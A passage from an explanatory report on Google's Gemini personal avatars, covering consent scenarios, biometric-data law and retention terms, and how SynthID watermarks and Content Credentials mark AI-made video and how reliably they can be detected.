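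Three journalists and executives are not a representative sample, and a public figure whose cameo is open to everyone attracts more mischief than someone who shares an avatar with a few relatives. Fowler's experience is the most relevant to Gemini because people he knew made the clips of him. It suggests that limiting access to friends reduces the number of people who can misuse an avatar, but that those friends may still make jokes the owner doesn't find funny.

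OpenAI closed the Sora app after less than seven months. In announcing the decision in March 2026, it cited growing demand for computing power and said the research team would focus on simulating the physical world, in the hope of advancing robotics. It didn't mention cameos in that explanation, so the closure is poor evidence that sharing likenesses failed as an idea. But the closure shows that an owner's control over clips can end with the service. If a stranger had downloaded a video containing someone's cameo, the stranger still had the file after the cameo's owner could no longer look up the video in Sora.

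### A friend makes you confess to a crime

According to Particle.news' *Google Opens Gemini Avatar to Paid Users, Raising Deepfake Risk Questions*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, PCWorld tested the feature and found that an avatar complied with a prompt to "admit to a crime". The videos were reportedly very convincing. The summary doesn't name the crime or give the prompt's exact wording, both of which affect how much harm such a video could do. A confession to stealing from an employer could ruin someone, whereas a confession to stealing the Mona Lisa would be taken as a joke.

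At the time of the test, people could use only their own avatars, so the person who appeared to confess had presumably asked for the clip. By the argument from consent, it wronged nobody. Particle.news treats the clip as a sign that misuse is possible despite Google's controls. That is a fair point about the filter, but it would have been stranger for Google to stop an adult from making a crime sketch about themselves.

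Suppose you share your avatar with a friend, who types the same prompt and names the shop where you work. You agreed to the recording, the clone, and this friend making clips of you. Whether that covers the confession depends on what the two of you understood. It probably does if you have been sending each other absurd crime stories for years, but it doesn't if you shared the avatar for a wedding video.

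Publishing a clip has to be judged separately from making it. If the friend shows you the fake confession and then deletes it, little harm is done, even if you dislike it. If they post it in a group chat that includes a colleague, having your permission to joke about you is a poor excuse. The colleague may well believe the clip, because the face and voice are yours and the setting is familiar. You can stop sharing your avatar with the friend, but the clip remains wherever they sent it.

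Google can tell whether the avatar in a prompt belongs to the person typing it, so it could treat these two requests differently without having to judge the joke. It could let owners make their own avatars confess to anything that is otherwise allowed, and refuse the same request from a recipient or send it to the owner for approval. This would fit Brichtova's aim better than one filter for everybody, because the same words are much more likely to be harmful when someone else writes them. We can't tell from the PCWorld test whether Google does this, because the test didn't involve a recipient.

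### A couple separates

Two people who live together share their avatars with each other and set no expiry date. They make clips for birthdays, some for their children, and a few they would not want anyone else to see, and two years later they separate.

When a couple separates, each partner can remove the other's access to their avatar, which stops new clips. But they have to remember to do it, and a shared avatar is easy to overlook when they are also separating bank accounts and changing streaming passwords. If they had set the permission to expire every six months, either of them could have ended it by not renewing it.

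Clips made during the relationship are harder to judge. Both people agreed to them at the time, so keeping them isn't obviously wrong, just as keeping old photographs isn't. But agreeing that a partner may have a clip doesn't give them permission to publish it. This was true before the breakup too, though a breach is more likely afterward. It also seems decent to delete a private clip when the person in it asks, even if they were once happy for it to exist.

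Besides keeping old photographs, a resentful former partner can use a shared avatar to make new material in the owner's voice until the owner removes them as a recipient. They can claim that the material dates from the relationship, and the owner may not be able to prove otherwise from memory alone. It therefore makes sense for the owner to remove a recipient before telling them about the separation, particularly if the owner is afraid of them.

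An abusive partner who demands passwords as proof of trust can also demand access to an avatar, and will probably notice if it disappears from the list. The owner may therefore not be free to use Google's removal option. An expiry date set at the start might be slightly safer, because the owner can blame the software when access ends.

### An employer asks staff to enrol

Google turned personal avatars on by default for organisations that use Vids. This doesn't require anyone to enrol, but it lets a manager ask for avatars without first asking the company to enable them.

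A firm might ask its safety trainer to enrol so that she can appear in instruction videos. She can say no, but she may worry that refusing would hurt her next appraisal. Her agreement is more convincing if the firm offers a real alternative, which is easy in Vids because its stock presenters can read the same script.

She also needs to know what she is agreeing to. If she is the only one who can use her avatar, she has to make the clips herself and can reject any script she thinks is wrong. That protection weakens if the firm wants access to the avatar, or asks for a photo to make a custom one that colleagues can copy along with the project.

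An employee's avatar clips may remain in use after she leaves her job. Vids projects are stored in Google Drive, and Google Workspace lets administrators transfer a departing employee's Drive files to someone else. Two years after she leaves, her avatar could still be telling new staff to follow a procedure she now considers dangerous. An ordinary training film has the same problem, but an avatar clip can contain instructions she never delivered in person, and a colleague may be able to edit the project.

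Under the agreement that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached with film and television studios in 2023, a studio that wants to use a digital replica of an actor generally needs consent based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use. A firm could ask its employees for the same kind of consent without a union contract. "You may use my avatar in the 2026 fire safety course until I leave" is a much better permission than "I agree to have an avatar", because both sides can tell when the firm has gone beyond it.

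### An owner dies

When an owner dies, the permissions they gave remain in place, but the only person who could withdraw or clarify them is gone. If a man has shared his avatar with his daughter and set an expiry date, her access should end on that date. If he set none, she can presumably keep making clips for as long as his account exists. Google may delete a personal account after two years without activity, and its Inactive Account Manager lets people arrange in advance for it to be deleted sooner. Relatives who know his password could also sign in and use the avatar as if they were him.

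What the owner agreed to depends a lot on what he said. A dying father might enrol so that his daughter can make birthday messages for her children. He has then agreed to the clone and its purpose, though not to each message. That permission would cover a greeting in his usual manner, but not a clip in which he takes her side in a quarrel over his will, even though the avatar and the recipient are the same.

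If he died suddenly after sharing the avatar for a holiday joke, there is much less evidence of what he would have wanted. His daughter may be right that he would have loved the birthday messages, but she is guessing, and she has a stake in the answer. It is safer to ask what he said or did that supports her guess, and not to use the avatar if there is nothing.

Other relatives, such as his widow, might find a new video of him unbearable, and they can hardly avoid it if it arrives in the family chat. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studied AI re-creations of the dead in 2024, recommended seeking consent both from the person whose data the system uses and from those who will interact with it. For an avatar clip, the daughter could simply ask her mother before sending it.

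This quickly led to a public dispute over OpenAI's Sora, which required living people to opt in through cameos but let users depict historical figures, who could not opt in. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate objected, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of him. It also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to stop using that person's likeness. A private person's family can't count on that kind of attention, so an owner who cares what happens to their avatar should set an expiry date and tell the recipient what it is for.

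## The recordings as biometric data

Google keeps the recording used to make a user's clips, attached to a named account, regardless of what happens to the clips. Biometric data comes from physical or behavioural traits that can identify a person, and several laws restrict what companies can do with it. Whether those laws cover an avatar depends partly on whether the question is about the original recording, the data that Google's software derives from it, or the finished clips.

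### What Google keeps, and what for

Google stores the recording in the user's Google Account. It uses the recording, and data derived from it, to make content with the avatar and to protect "Google, our users, and the public". Human reviewers may help with the safety work. Google promises not to sell recordings or use them to identify anyone, and not to train its generative models on them "except to address abuse or harm". In the avatar section of its Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, Google repeats the training promise and its exception, but doesn't mention reviewers, sale or identification.

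These promises cover only generative models, which are one kind of AI. Google may also use recordings to improve safety and security across its services, so it could presumably train other software on them, such as a detector of fake enrolments. Most owners probably wouldn't mind helping YouTube catch impostors, but few would expect their recordings to be used this way when they enrol to make a birthday video.

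Google's promise not to sell recordings doesn't rule out sharing them. Its general privacy policy lets it share data with contractors who process it for Google, and with authorities who make valid legal demands.

Google defines "your recordings" as the recordings of the user's face and voice, and mentions derived data separately. Read literally, its promises about identification, sale and training cover only the recordings, though Google may well have meant both. Google doesn't disclose what the derived data consists of, but it could include a face embedding, which is what a company would use to identify people.

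Generated clips have less protection than the recording of the user's face. Google counts generated video among the data it collects from Gemini users. If the Keep Activity setting is on, Google can use their saved activity to train generative models, and its avatar terms make no exception for clips. Google could therefore train on a clip that shows the user's face even if it doesn't train on the recording. A selfie uploaded with a prompt also gets this weaker protection. If the user turns the setting off, Google stops using future chats for training, unless the user sends feedback.

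| Data | Where Google keeps it | Can it train generative models on it? | When Google deletes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | Google Account or YouTube channel | Only to address abuse or harm | At the owner's request, or after three years without use |
| Derived data | Not disclosed | Not clearly ruled out | Not stated separately |
| Clip in a Gemini chat | The user's Gemini activity | Yes, if Keep Activity is on | After 18 months by default |

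Human reviewers look at a sample of chats, which Google keeps for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before contractors see them. This hides the user's identity reasonably well if the chat is a question about tax, but less well if it includes a video of the user's face.

### What deletion leaves behind

Owners can delete the recording at any time in their Google Account. Google says this removes their "recorded selfie and voice data" from its systems, but gives no deadline. Its general retention policy allows about two months for ordinary deletion and up to six months for backups.

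Google may keep some avatar recordings after users delete them. In June, the Delete button in Gemini took users to the selfie video page of their account, where they also manage recordings made for other purposes. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* says the company may keep a deleted selfie video "for a little while" as a security measure, and for longer if the user has broken a policy. It doesn't say whether this applies to avatar recordings.

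Google deletes the recording after three years without use or access. Someone who makes one clip in December 2026 and then forgets about the avatar should lose the recording in December 2029. Since Google may delete an abandoned account after two years, the rule mainly protects people who still read their Gmail but have forgotten they enrolled. Google doesn't say whether a clip made by a friend counts as use. If it does, a friend who makes a clip every year could keep the recording in storage indefinitely.

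YouTube stores its own recordings with the user's channel, on nearly identical terms, according to Google's *Your data and using AI features on YouTube*. Deleting one set doesn't affect the other, so someone who enrolled in both places has to delete each set separately. YouTube also keeps the prompts and videos from its AI features for up to 18 months while they are connected to the account, and for up to three years once they no longer are.

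Published clips and other people's remixes of them remain online after the owner deletes the avatar. On YouTube, the creator of a Short can remove video remixes of it by opting it out of remixing. They have no similar way to remove downloaded copies, which may contain enough speech for someone to clone the owner's voice again. If an owner has posted several talking clips, deleting the recording removes the best sample of their voice but leaves those clips as other samples.

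### Work accounts

Organisations that pay for Google Workspace have a separate contract with stronger general terms. Google (2026) tells them it won't have people review their content, or train generative models on it outside the organisation, without permission. Administrators decide how long to keep chats with Gemini. The *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* gives Google at most 180 days to carry out a deletion, unless European law requires it to keep the data.

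It is less clear how the Workspace terms fit with the avatar terms. Google's privacy page for Workspace doesn't mention avatars, and its avatar page mentions business customers only when discussing who else may receive their data. The avatar terms allow a reviewer to check an employee's enrolment, but the Workspace terms require permission. Google might treat enrolling as permission, but it would then have to decide whether the employee or the employer had given it.

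Where European data protection law applies, the addendum makes Google a "processor", which handles data on the customer's instructions. The employer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. An employer that asks staff to enrol therefore takes on legal duties of its own.

### Three definitions of biometric data

Google acknowledges that avatar data "may be considered biometric data in certain jurisdictions", so whether a recording counts as biometric data can depend on which law applies.

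The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A video of a face is personal data, but it generally becomes biometric data only when software measures the face. Article 9, which bans the use of especially sensitive data without explicit consent or another exception, covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely.

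Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 instead lists what it covers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, but in 2017 a federal judge ruled in *Rivera v. Google* that a face template made from a photograph could still count. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the data must at least be capable of identifying someone. A company that collects such data needs the person's written release, and must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Google's three-year limit for unused avatars may well come from this rule.

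The Texas statute has a similar list, with "record" of face geometry instead of "scan". It requires companies to give notice and get consent before capturing such data for a commercial purpose. Since January 2026, Texas has exempted much of the processing involved in developing and offering AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

If Google computes a face embedding from the recording, it could use the embedding only to keep the owner's face consistent in clips, or it could also compare it with a later recording to check that the same person has enrolled again. The table gives the most likely reading of each law.

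| Data and use | GDPR definition | GDPR Article 9 | Illinois | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original video, with no face measurements | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Embedding used only to make clips | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Probably exempt |
| Embedding also used to match faces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last Texas entry is unclear because the state also exempts some AI systems that prevent fraud.

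Google's statement that it doesn't identify anyone can therefore decide the matter under Article 9, and probably in Texas, because both depend on what the company does with the data. The statement helps much less in Illinois because, if the courts follow *Zellmer*, the outcome depends on whether the embedding could identify the owner, and Google already knows whose account it belongs to.

The statement would be hard to reconcile with using avatar recordings for the sign-in feature that Google introduced on 23 July. A user who can't get into their account records a new selfie video, and Google checks whether the face matches one they saved earlier. If Google used an avatar recording for this check, it would be using it to identify the owner. Google lists avatars and sign-in as uses of selfie video on the same help page, but doesn't say whether one recording can be used for both. One sign that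 it keeps them separate is that Workspace users can make avatars but can't add a selfie video for sign-in.

### What Google has paid before

In 2022, Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle Illinois claims about Google Photos, which grouped pictures by the faces in them. It later agreed to an $8.75 million settlement over face and voice models of Illinois students who used its education accounts. In May 2025, it settled with Texas for $1.375 billion, which covered claims about location tracking and private browsing as well as biometric data.

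Illinois lets individuals sue, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Since 2024, repeated collection of the same data in the same way counts only once per person. If 100,000 avatar owners in Illinois had a valid claim, the damages would be

100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

for negligence, and five times that for deliberate violations. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

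An avatar owner would have a weaker case than the people in the Google Photos suit, because owners make the recording themselves after Google has told them what it is for. Many of the people in that suit were in pictures that someone else uploaded. The photo-based avatar in Vids looks riskier for Google, because the person in the photo may never have seen Google's terms.

### Why Europeans can't enrol

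Google has given no reason for excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in its help pages or its July notice to administrators. The Keyword, a small technology site, reported that YouTube's avatars were also unavailable in Europe at launch.

Data protection law is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. All three places have similar rules on biometric data. The EU's AI Act explains the pattern less well because it doesn't bind Switzerland or the UK. The pattern is only weak evidence, because companies often treat the three as one region when they launch products.

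The maximum fine for violating the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $14 billion.

Actual fines have been far smaller, but they show that a company can be fined even when people agree to the processing. PPC Land's *Google users who delete their selfie video lose access to some features* describes two Spanish cases. In March 2026 the regulator fined Yoti, which sells age checks, €950,000, partly for obtaining consent to research use through pre-ticked boxes. In November 2025 it fined the airport operator AENA €1.8 million for failing to assess the risks properly before introducing facial recognition. Explicit consent from avatar owners would therefore not have been enough if Google had skipped the risk assessment.

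European law doesn't rule out the product itself. Synthesia, a London company, sells avatars made from customers' own recordings. Google may have decided to do the legal work later, or it may have had a commercial reason unrelated to biometrics.

### Is storing the recording a serious risk?

People can't replace their face after a leak, the way they can a password. In 2015, hackers stole the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people from the US government's personnel office, and those people can't replace their fingerprints either. An avatar recording may be more useful to a criminal than a fingerprint, because it shows the person alone, in good light and from several angles, speaking clearly, which is what a cloning tool needs. Deleting the recording after a leak wouldn't remove the stolen copies.

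A company can also find new uses for data it already has. When people submit selfie videos to sign in or unlock services, Google asks whether it may use the videos to improve facial recognition and age estimation. The setting is optional, and Google doesn't say that it covers avatar recordings. But *Google wants to store a selfie video of your face*, by the security company Malwarebytes, advises readers not to enable selfie sign-in, partly because their faces could help refine Google's biometric systems. Avatar owners could reasonably worry that Google will ask for the same permission to use their recordings, or change its terms.

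However, most people's faces are already online, and so are many people's voices. A criminal who wants to clone someone with a YouTube channel can use their public videos instead of breaking into Google. People can also use Gemini without making an avatar, and those who make one can delete it the same day.

The reply is convincing for the YouTuber but much less so for a teacher with a private Instagram account and no public recordings of her voice, because Google's copy might be the only good sample a thief could get. Deletion protects better against new uses than against leaks, as long as owners hear about a new use in time. It also takes little effort, since the teacher can make her clip, download it and delete the recording, then enroll again in a few minutes if she wants another clip next year.

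### Can anyone check?

Outsiders have little way to test Google's promises about avatars. Google hasn't named an independent audit of the feature, and users who delete their avatars can't check whether every copy is gone.

Business customers have somewhat more information. Google commits to an outside audit of its security controls at least once every 12 months and lets customers read the reports. These cover a list of services, and an audit of Workspace as a whole needn't test whether a deleted face recording has actually been erased. Customers under European data protection law may also send in their own auditor, but because of the regional exclusion, few organisations that can use avatars are likely to have that right.

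For consumers, the main outside check is a 20-year order that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed in 2011, after Google used Gmail users' data to start a social network called Buzz. It forbids Google to misrepresent its privacy practices and requires an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford University, had exposed the tracking by examining what Google's code did in the browser, but outside researchers can't inspect a face recording on Google's servers in the same way.

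A broken promise to delete data is particularly hard to notice. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told users that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but the FTC found that it had kept the pictures until at least October 2019. In 2021 the FTC made the company delete those pictures, the face embeddings it had derived from users' photos without their express consent, and the models it had trained on users' photos.

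## Marking the video as AI-made

Google puts hidden marks in every video that Omni makes, so anyone who receives an avatar clip can check where it came from, even if the sender lies about it. Viewers need this check because people miss many good fakes when they rely on their eyes and ears.

An invisible watermark is a faint signal in the picture or sound. Google calls its version SynthID. Signed metadata is a record stored in the file separately from the picture, like the date in a photo file. The main standard for it is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A visible label is a logo or line of text that viewers can read without a tool. After-the-fact detection uses software to examine a finished video for statistical traces that generators tend to leave, so it doesn't need a mark.

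| Method | Who adds it | Who can read it | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible watermark | The company that runs the model | Anyone the company lets use its detector | Heavy alteration, deliberate attack |
| Signed metadata | The tool that makes or edits the file | Anyone with compatible software | Screenshots, format changes, many uploads |
| Visible label | The app, the platform or the person posting | Any viewer | Cropping, or reposting on another site |
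| After-the-fact detection | Nobody | Anyone with the software | Unfamiliar generators, loss of picture quality |

Google DeepMind says clips made in the Gemini app, Flow or YouTube carry both SynthID and Content Credentials. It doesn't list Vids, but Google promised at launch that all Omni videos would have SynthID. YouTube also puts a visible watermark on avatar clips that people publish or download from its tools.

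After-the-fact detection would be the most useful method if it worked reliably, since it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. In the summer, Nvidia released a detector for newsrooms that scores each frame and then the whole video. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, had mixed results with the demo.

### How SynthID hides a signal

A watermark much simpler than SynthID shows how software can reliably find a signal that nobody can see.

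A company could mark a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, by adding a secret pattern of +1 for a random half of the pixels and −1 for the rest. Nobody will notice a change of 1. To look for the mark, software multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pattern's value at that point, then averages the results. In an unmarked frame, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so the average is close to 0. In a marked frame, the average is close to 1 because every pixel contributes an extra 1, since (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1.

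If brightness typically varies by about 50 across the frame, chance alone moves the average by about

50 / √921,600 = 50 / 960 ≈ 0.05

A score of 1 is therefore about 19 times larger than a typical chance result. The score combines evidence from nearly a million pixels, each of which provides almost none on its own.

This simple mark would fail as soon as someone cropped the frame, because the pattern would no longer line up. SynthID uses two neural networks in place of a fixed pattern. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the version for still images. The encoder, f, takes a finished image x and returns a nearly identical one with the mark in it. The detector, g, examines an image and computes a score. Google DeepMind trains the two together to make this quantity as small as possible:

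E [ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as a crop, a rotation or compression. The penalty ℓ is large when the detector gives the wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The first term penalises the detector for missing a mark after an alteration, and the second for finding a mark that isn't there. E is again an average, here over images and alterations. Because the networks are trained on altered images, they learn a signal that is still detectable after such alterations.

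The condition at the end keeps the mark invisible by requiring the visible difference between the original and the marked image, d, to stay below a limit, ε. A higher limit would make the mark tougher but easier to see. Automatic measures of visibility miss some obvious flaws, so Gowal and colleagues also had people look for flaws in marked and unmarked images. Line drawings and nearly uniform images have little detail to hide a signal in, so Google can choose to leave them unmarked.

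SynthID's encoder works on finished output, so Google can use the same method for Omni, Nano Banana and later models. Google said in 2024 that SynthID marks every frame of a video. It marks the sound separately, so a checker can find the watermark in the frames but not the sound, or the reverse.

The mark can also carry a message, called a payload. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image, far more than enough to give every clip in the world its own number. Google hasn't said that the mark in an avatar clip identifies the owner.

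### From a score to a verdict

Someone still has to decide how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, with "the input is not watermarked" as the default assumption. The test can go wrong in two ways:

- In a false positive, the detector finds a mark in an unmarked video. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked videos for which this happens.
- In a false negative, it misses a mark that is there. The false negative rate is the share of marked videos that it misses.

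As with a liveness check, a stricter threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To set the threshold, engineers first collect scores from n examples that they know to be unmarked. For a new clip they then calculate

p = (1 + number of unmarked examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose they have 9,999 unmarked examples, and 4 of them score at least as high as the clip. Then p = 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005. If they count any clip with p of 0.001 or less as marked, they would count this one, and they should wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of unmarked videos.

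They can also run the test in reverse, comparing the clip with examples they know are marked. If the clip's score would be ordinary for both marked and unmarked clips, the system can leave the result undecided. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for its checking tool, allows for unclear results, for example when someone has made only a very small edit.

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it adds up when a platform scans everything. In an invented collection of 10 million authentic, unmarked videos, the detector would raise

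10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 false alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on how many marked clips are in the collection. If there are 100,000 and the detector finds 99.7% of them, it raises 99,700 correct alarms, and about 91% of all its alarms are correct. If there are only 1,000, it raises 997 correct alarms, and the share falls to about 9%. A platform that removed videos automatically would need a much stricter threshold than a person checking one clip they already suspect.

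The 0.1% comes from the benchmark that Gowal and colleagues used. Google's help page gives no rate for the public tool. Video also needs its own threshold. A ten-second clip has 240 frames, and if a detector flagged the clip whenever any one frame passed the 0.1% test, and the frames erred independently, it would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

of unmarked clips. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the true figure would be lower, but the accuracy of an image detector clearly doesn't carry over to video unchanged.

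### What a result shows

According to Google's help page, a positive result means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the video. A video of a real event can therefore test positive if someone has used Omni to edit it, for example to brighten the stage in a father's video of a school play, or to remove a passer-by from the background of a genuine video of a mayor taking a bribe. OpenAI, which now uses SynthID too, describes a positive result more carefully, as a sign that one of its tools "likely processed" the content.

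The result also doesn't show whether anyone meant to deceive, because a birthday greeting gets the same mark as a fake confession. It doesn't show whether the person in the video consented either, because Google marks clips made from an enrolled avatar the same way as clips made from an uploaded photo of a colleague.

Google overstates what a negative result means. On its help page, it tells users that if the tool finds no mark, Google AI didn't make or edit the video, but further down it says that many alterations can make a mark undetectable. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) takes the better position that a negative result is inconclusive, since someone may have stripped the signals. OpenAI also tells developers that the content may come from an older model that didn't add them.

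Other companies' models are a bigger gap. Imagine 10,000 clips, of which 1,000 are AI-made, 300 of them with Google's tools. A check for Google's mark finds nearly all of the 300. The other 700 fakes test negative along with about 9,000 real clips, so a clip with a negative result still has a chance of

700 / 9,700 ≈ 7%

of being AI-made. Before the check, the chance was 10%.

### How well the mark survives

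Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs, with 30 common alterations and a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they varied the strength of the alterations at random, the detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. At the greatest strength, it found 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the best rival. When they combined several alterations at that strength, it found 98.06%.

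These results are excellent, and the alterations tested included compression and cropping, which most shared clips go through. But the company that built the system ran the test, and it used still images and a different version of the system from the one in its products. The test also covered the ordinary kinds of alterations that a phone or social media app makes, not attempts to destroy the mark.

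Independent tests are smaller and less favorable. EBU Spotlight found that the detector missed the watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. It warns that heavy compression or filters can also cause misses, but doesn't give an error rate. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites a study by Han and colleagues in which even basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal. That doesn't necessarily contradict Google's figures, because a weakened signal can still score above the detection threshold.

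The mark holds up much less well against deliberate attempts to remove it. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a general attack on image watermarks. IEEE Spectrum reported that it removed SynthID from 79% of test images, a figure Google disputed. *MarkNull* (2026) describes attacks on 20 pictures from Imagen 3, an older Google image model, after which Gemini was used to check whether the mark was still there. SynthID withstood one type of attack but suffered "a catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones.

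Twenty pictures are too few to measure an attack's success rate precisely. Even if an attack worked on all 20, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. But 20 pictures are enough to show that a skilled attacker can often succeed. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. None of these tests used Omni video, where an attacker has to deal with hundreds of frames and a soundtrack.

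Android Authority reported in June that SynthID is "permanently embedded" in every avatar clip. The owner cannot turn the mark off, but Google's help page concedes that it can be removed. Even an intact mark is useful only while somebody runs a detector that can read it. Gowal and colleagues expect Google to have several versions of the mark in circulation over the years, so someone who finds a 2026 clip in 2046 will need Google, or a successor, to have kept support for the old version.

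### Content Credentials, and why they get lost

Content Credentials can give a viewer much more information than a watermark. When a tool makes a video, it records what it did, for example that an AI model generated the whole clip. It also computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It adds the hash to the record, then signs the record with a key that only the company holds.

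Anyone with compatible software can then compute the hash again and compare it with the one in the record. If they match, the file hasn't changed since the company signed it. The software checks who signed it using the public key that matches the secret key. If someone later edits the file, the editing tool can add its own signed entry, so the record shows the file's history.

The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement could still be false. A signature can also help show that a video is genuine, which SynthID can't do. Some cameras sign their recordings, and YouTube can use those signatures to show a "Captured with a camera" notice. The scene in front of the camera may still have been staged.

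Content Credentials are easily lost because they are tied to one exact file. Platforms usually convert an uploaded video into several new files for different screens and connection speeds. The old hash doesn't match any of them, so a platform that wants to keep the record has to check it at upload and sign a new one. Many discard it instead, sometimes along with all other metadata, to protect users who don't realise that a file contains their location. A screen recording is also a new file, so it never has the record.

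In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was AI-made, and it did so in the description.

Gemini may be unable to read even an intact record. It supports only Content Credentials that are version 2.2 or later and come from products on an approved list, and it can't read records that an app stores separately from the file. YouTube accepts version 2.1, so a clip could get an AI label there and an error message in Gemini.

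SynthID is Google's watermark, and C2PA's standard covers the signed record. The Next Web blurred the two when it described SynthID as something OpenAI had adopted "under the C2PA open standard". The watermark and the record work well together, because the watermark tends to survive when the record is lost. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* notes that an identifier in the watermark could help software find the record again.

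### Other companies' marks

The absence of a watermark is stronger evidence that a clip isn't AI-made when more companies use the same watermark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May and to audio at the end of July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, as partners, and says Apple will follow. ElevenLabs announced in May that it would adopt SynthID, but it wasn't among the four companies whose marks Google's public detector could read in October. This gap matters for avatars because a voice-cloning service is an obvious way to put new words into a clip.

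Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and a detector for it. According to EBU Spotlight, Reuters found in July that the detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. TikTok has launched a separate checker for content made with ByteDance's tools. Someone who receives a suspicious clip from an unknown source may have to try several websites. People who generate video with an open model on their own computer don't have to add any mark.

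### How to check a clip

The simplest way to check an avatar clip is to upload it to Gemini and ask whether Google AI created or edited it. The user must sign in, and the video must be shorter than 90 seconds and no larger than 100 MB, which an avatar clip easily is. The daily limit is about ten videos, or five minutes of footage. Uploading the original file is best, because a screen recording loses the Content Credentials and may weaken the watermark.

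Google says Gemini scans the picture and the sound separately and lists the parts where it found SynthID. Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" to answer, so its reply to a vague question such as "Is this real?" may mix scan results with guesses. Asking specifically about SynthID should make the two easier to tell apart.

Sources disagree about what Chrome and Search can do with video. Google said at launch that people could verify Omni clips in both. Search Engine Journal reported the same day that Search could check images and that Chrome would follow within weeks, whereas Quartz (2026) listed video and audio as well. Google DeepMind's SynthID page now lists Gemini, Chrome and Search, but its Omni page still had the latter two as "coming soon" in November. Gemini is the safer place to start when checking a video.

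Gemini detects only Google's watermark. To check for the partners' marks, people need the SynthID Detector, a website that opened to everyone on 7 October, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Simons (2026) complains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Its advantage for private clips is that Google deletes the upload after returning the result, though it keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A clip uploaded to Gemini may stay in the user's activity for much longer.

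*YouTube startet Tool zur Erkennung KI-generierter Videos* (Hesse, 2026) reported on 4 December the launch of Verify AI, which lets anyone with a Google account check whether a YouTube video is AI-generated by pasting in its link. Until this week, users needed the video file to check it.

### Labels on YouTube

Viewers who would never think to check whether a video is AI-made can still see a visible label. YouTube puts its AI disclosure on every video made with its avatar tool, and creators can't remove it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

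Until this year, YouTube usually put its AI labels in the expanded description, where most viewers never look, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Since May, YouTube has been moving them to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts. This more prominent placement is for photorealistic videos. A cartoon version of the user is still labeled in the description, which seems reasonable because few people would mistake it for footage.

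Clips made in the Gemini app and then uploaded to YouTube are less certain to be labeled. YouTube adds a label automatically if the file has valid Content Credentials showing that AI made the entire video. A video in which a vlogger inserts ten seconds of her avatar into ten minutes of real footage doesn't meet that condition, so YouTube relies on its own detection system or on her answering "Yes" to a question about AI use when she uploads. In *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, YouTube asks creators with realistic AI material to give that answer. It hasn't explained how its detection system works, and creators can contest the system's labels.

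A label on YouTube also doesn't carry over if someone downloads the vlogger's video and posts it elsewhere, so the next platform has to detect the marks itself.

### Do people check, and do they believe the label?

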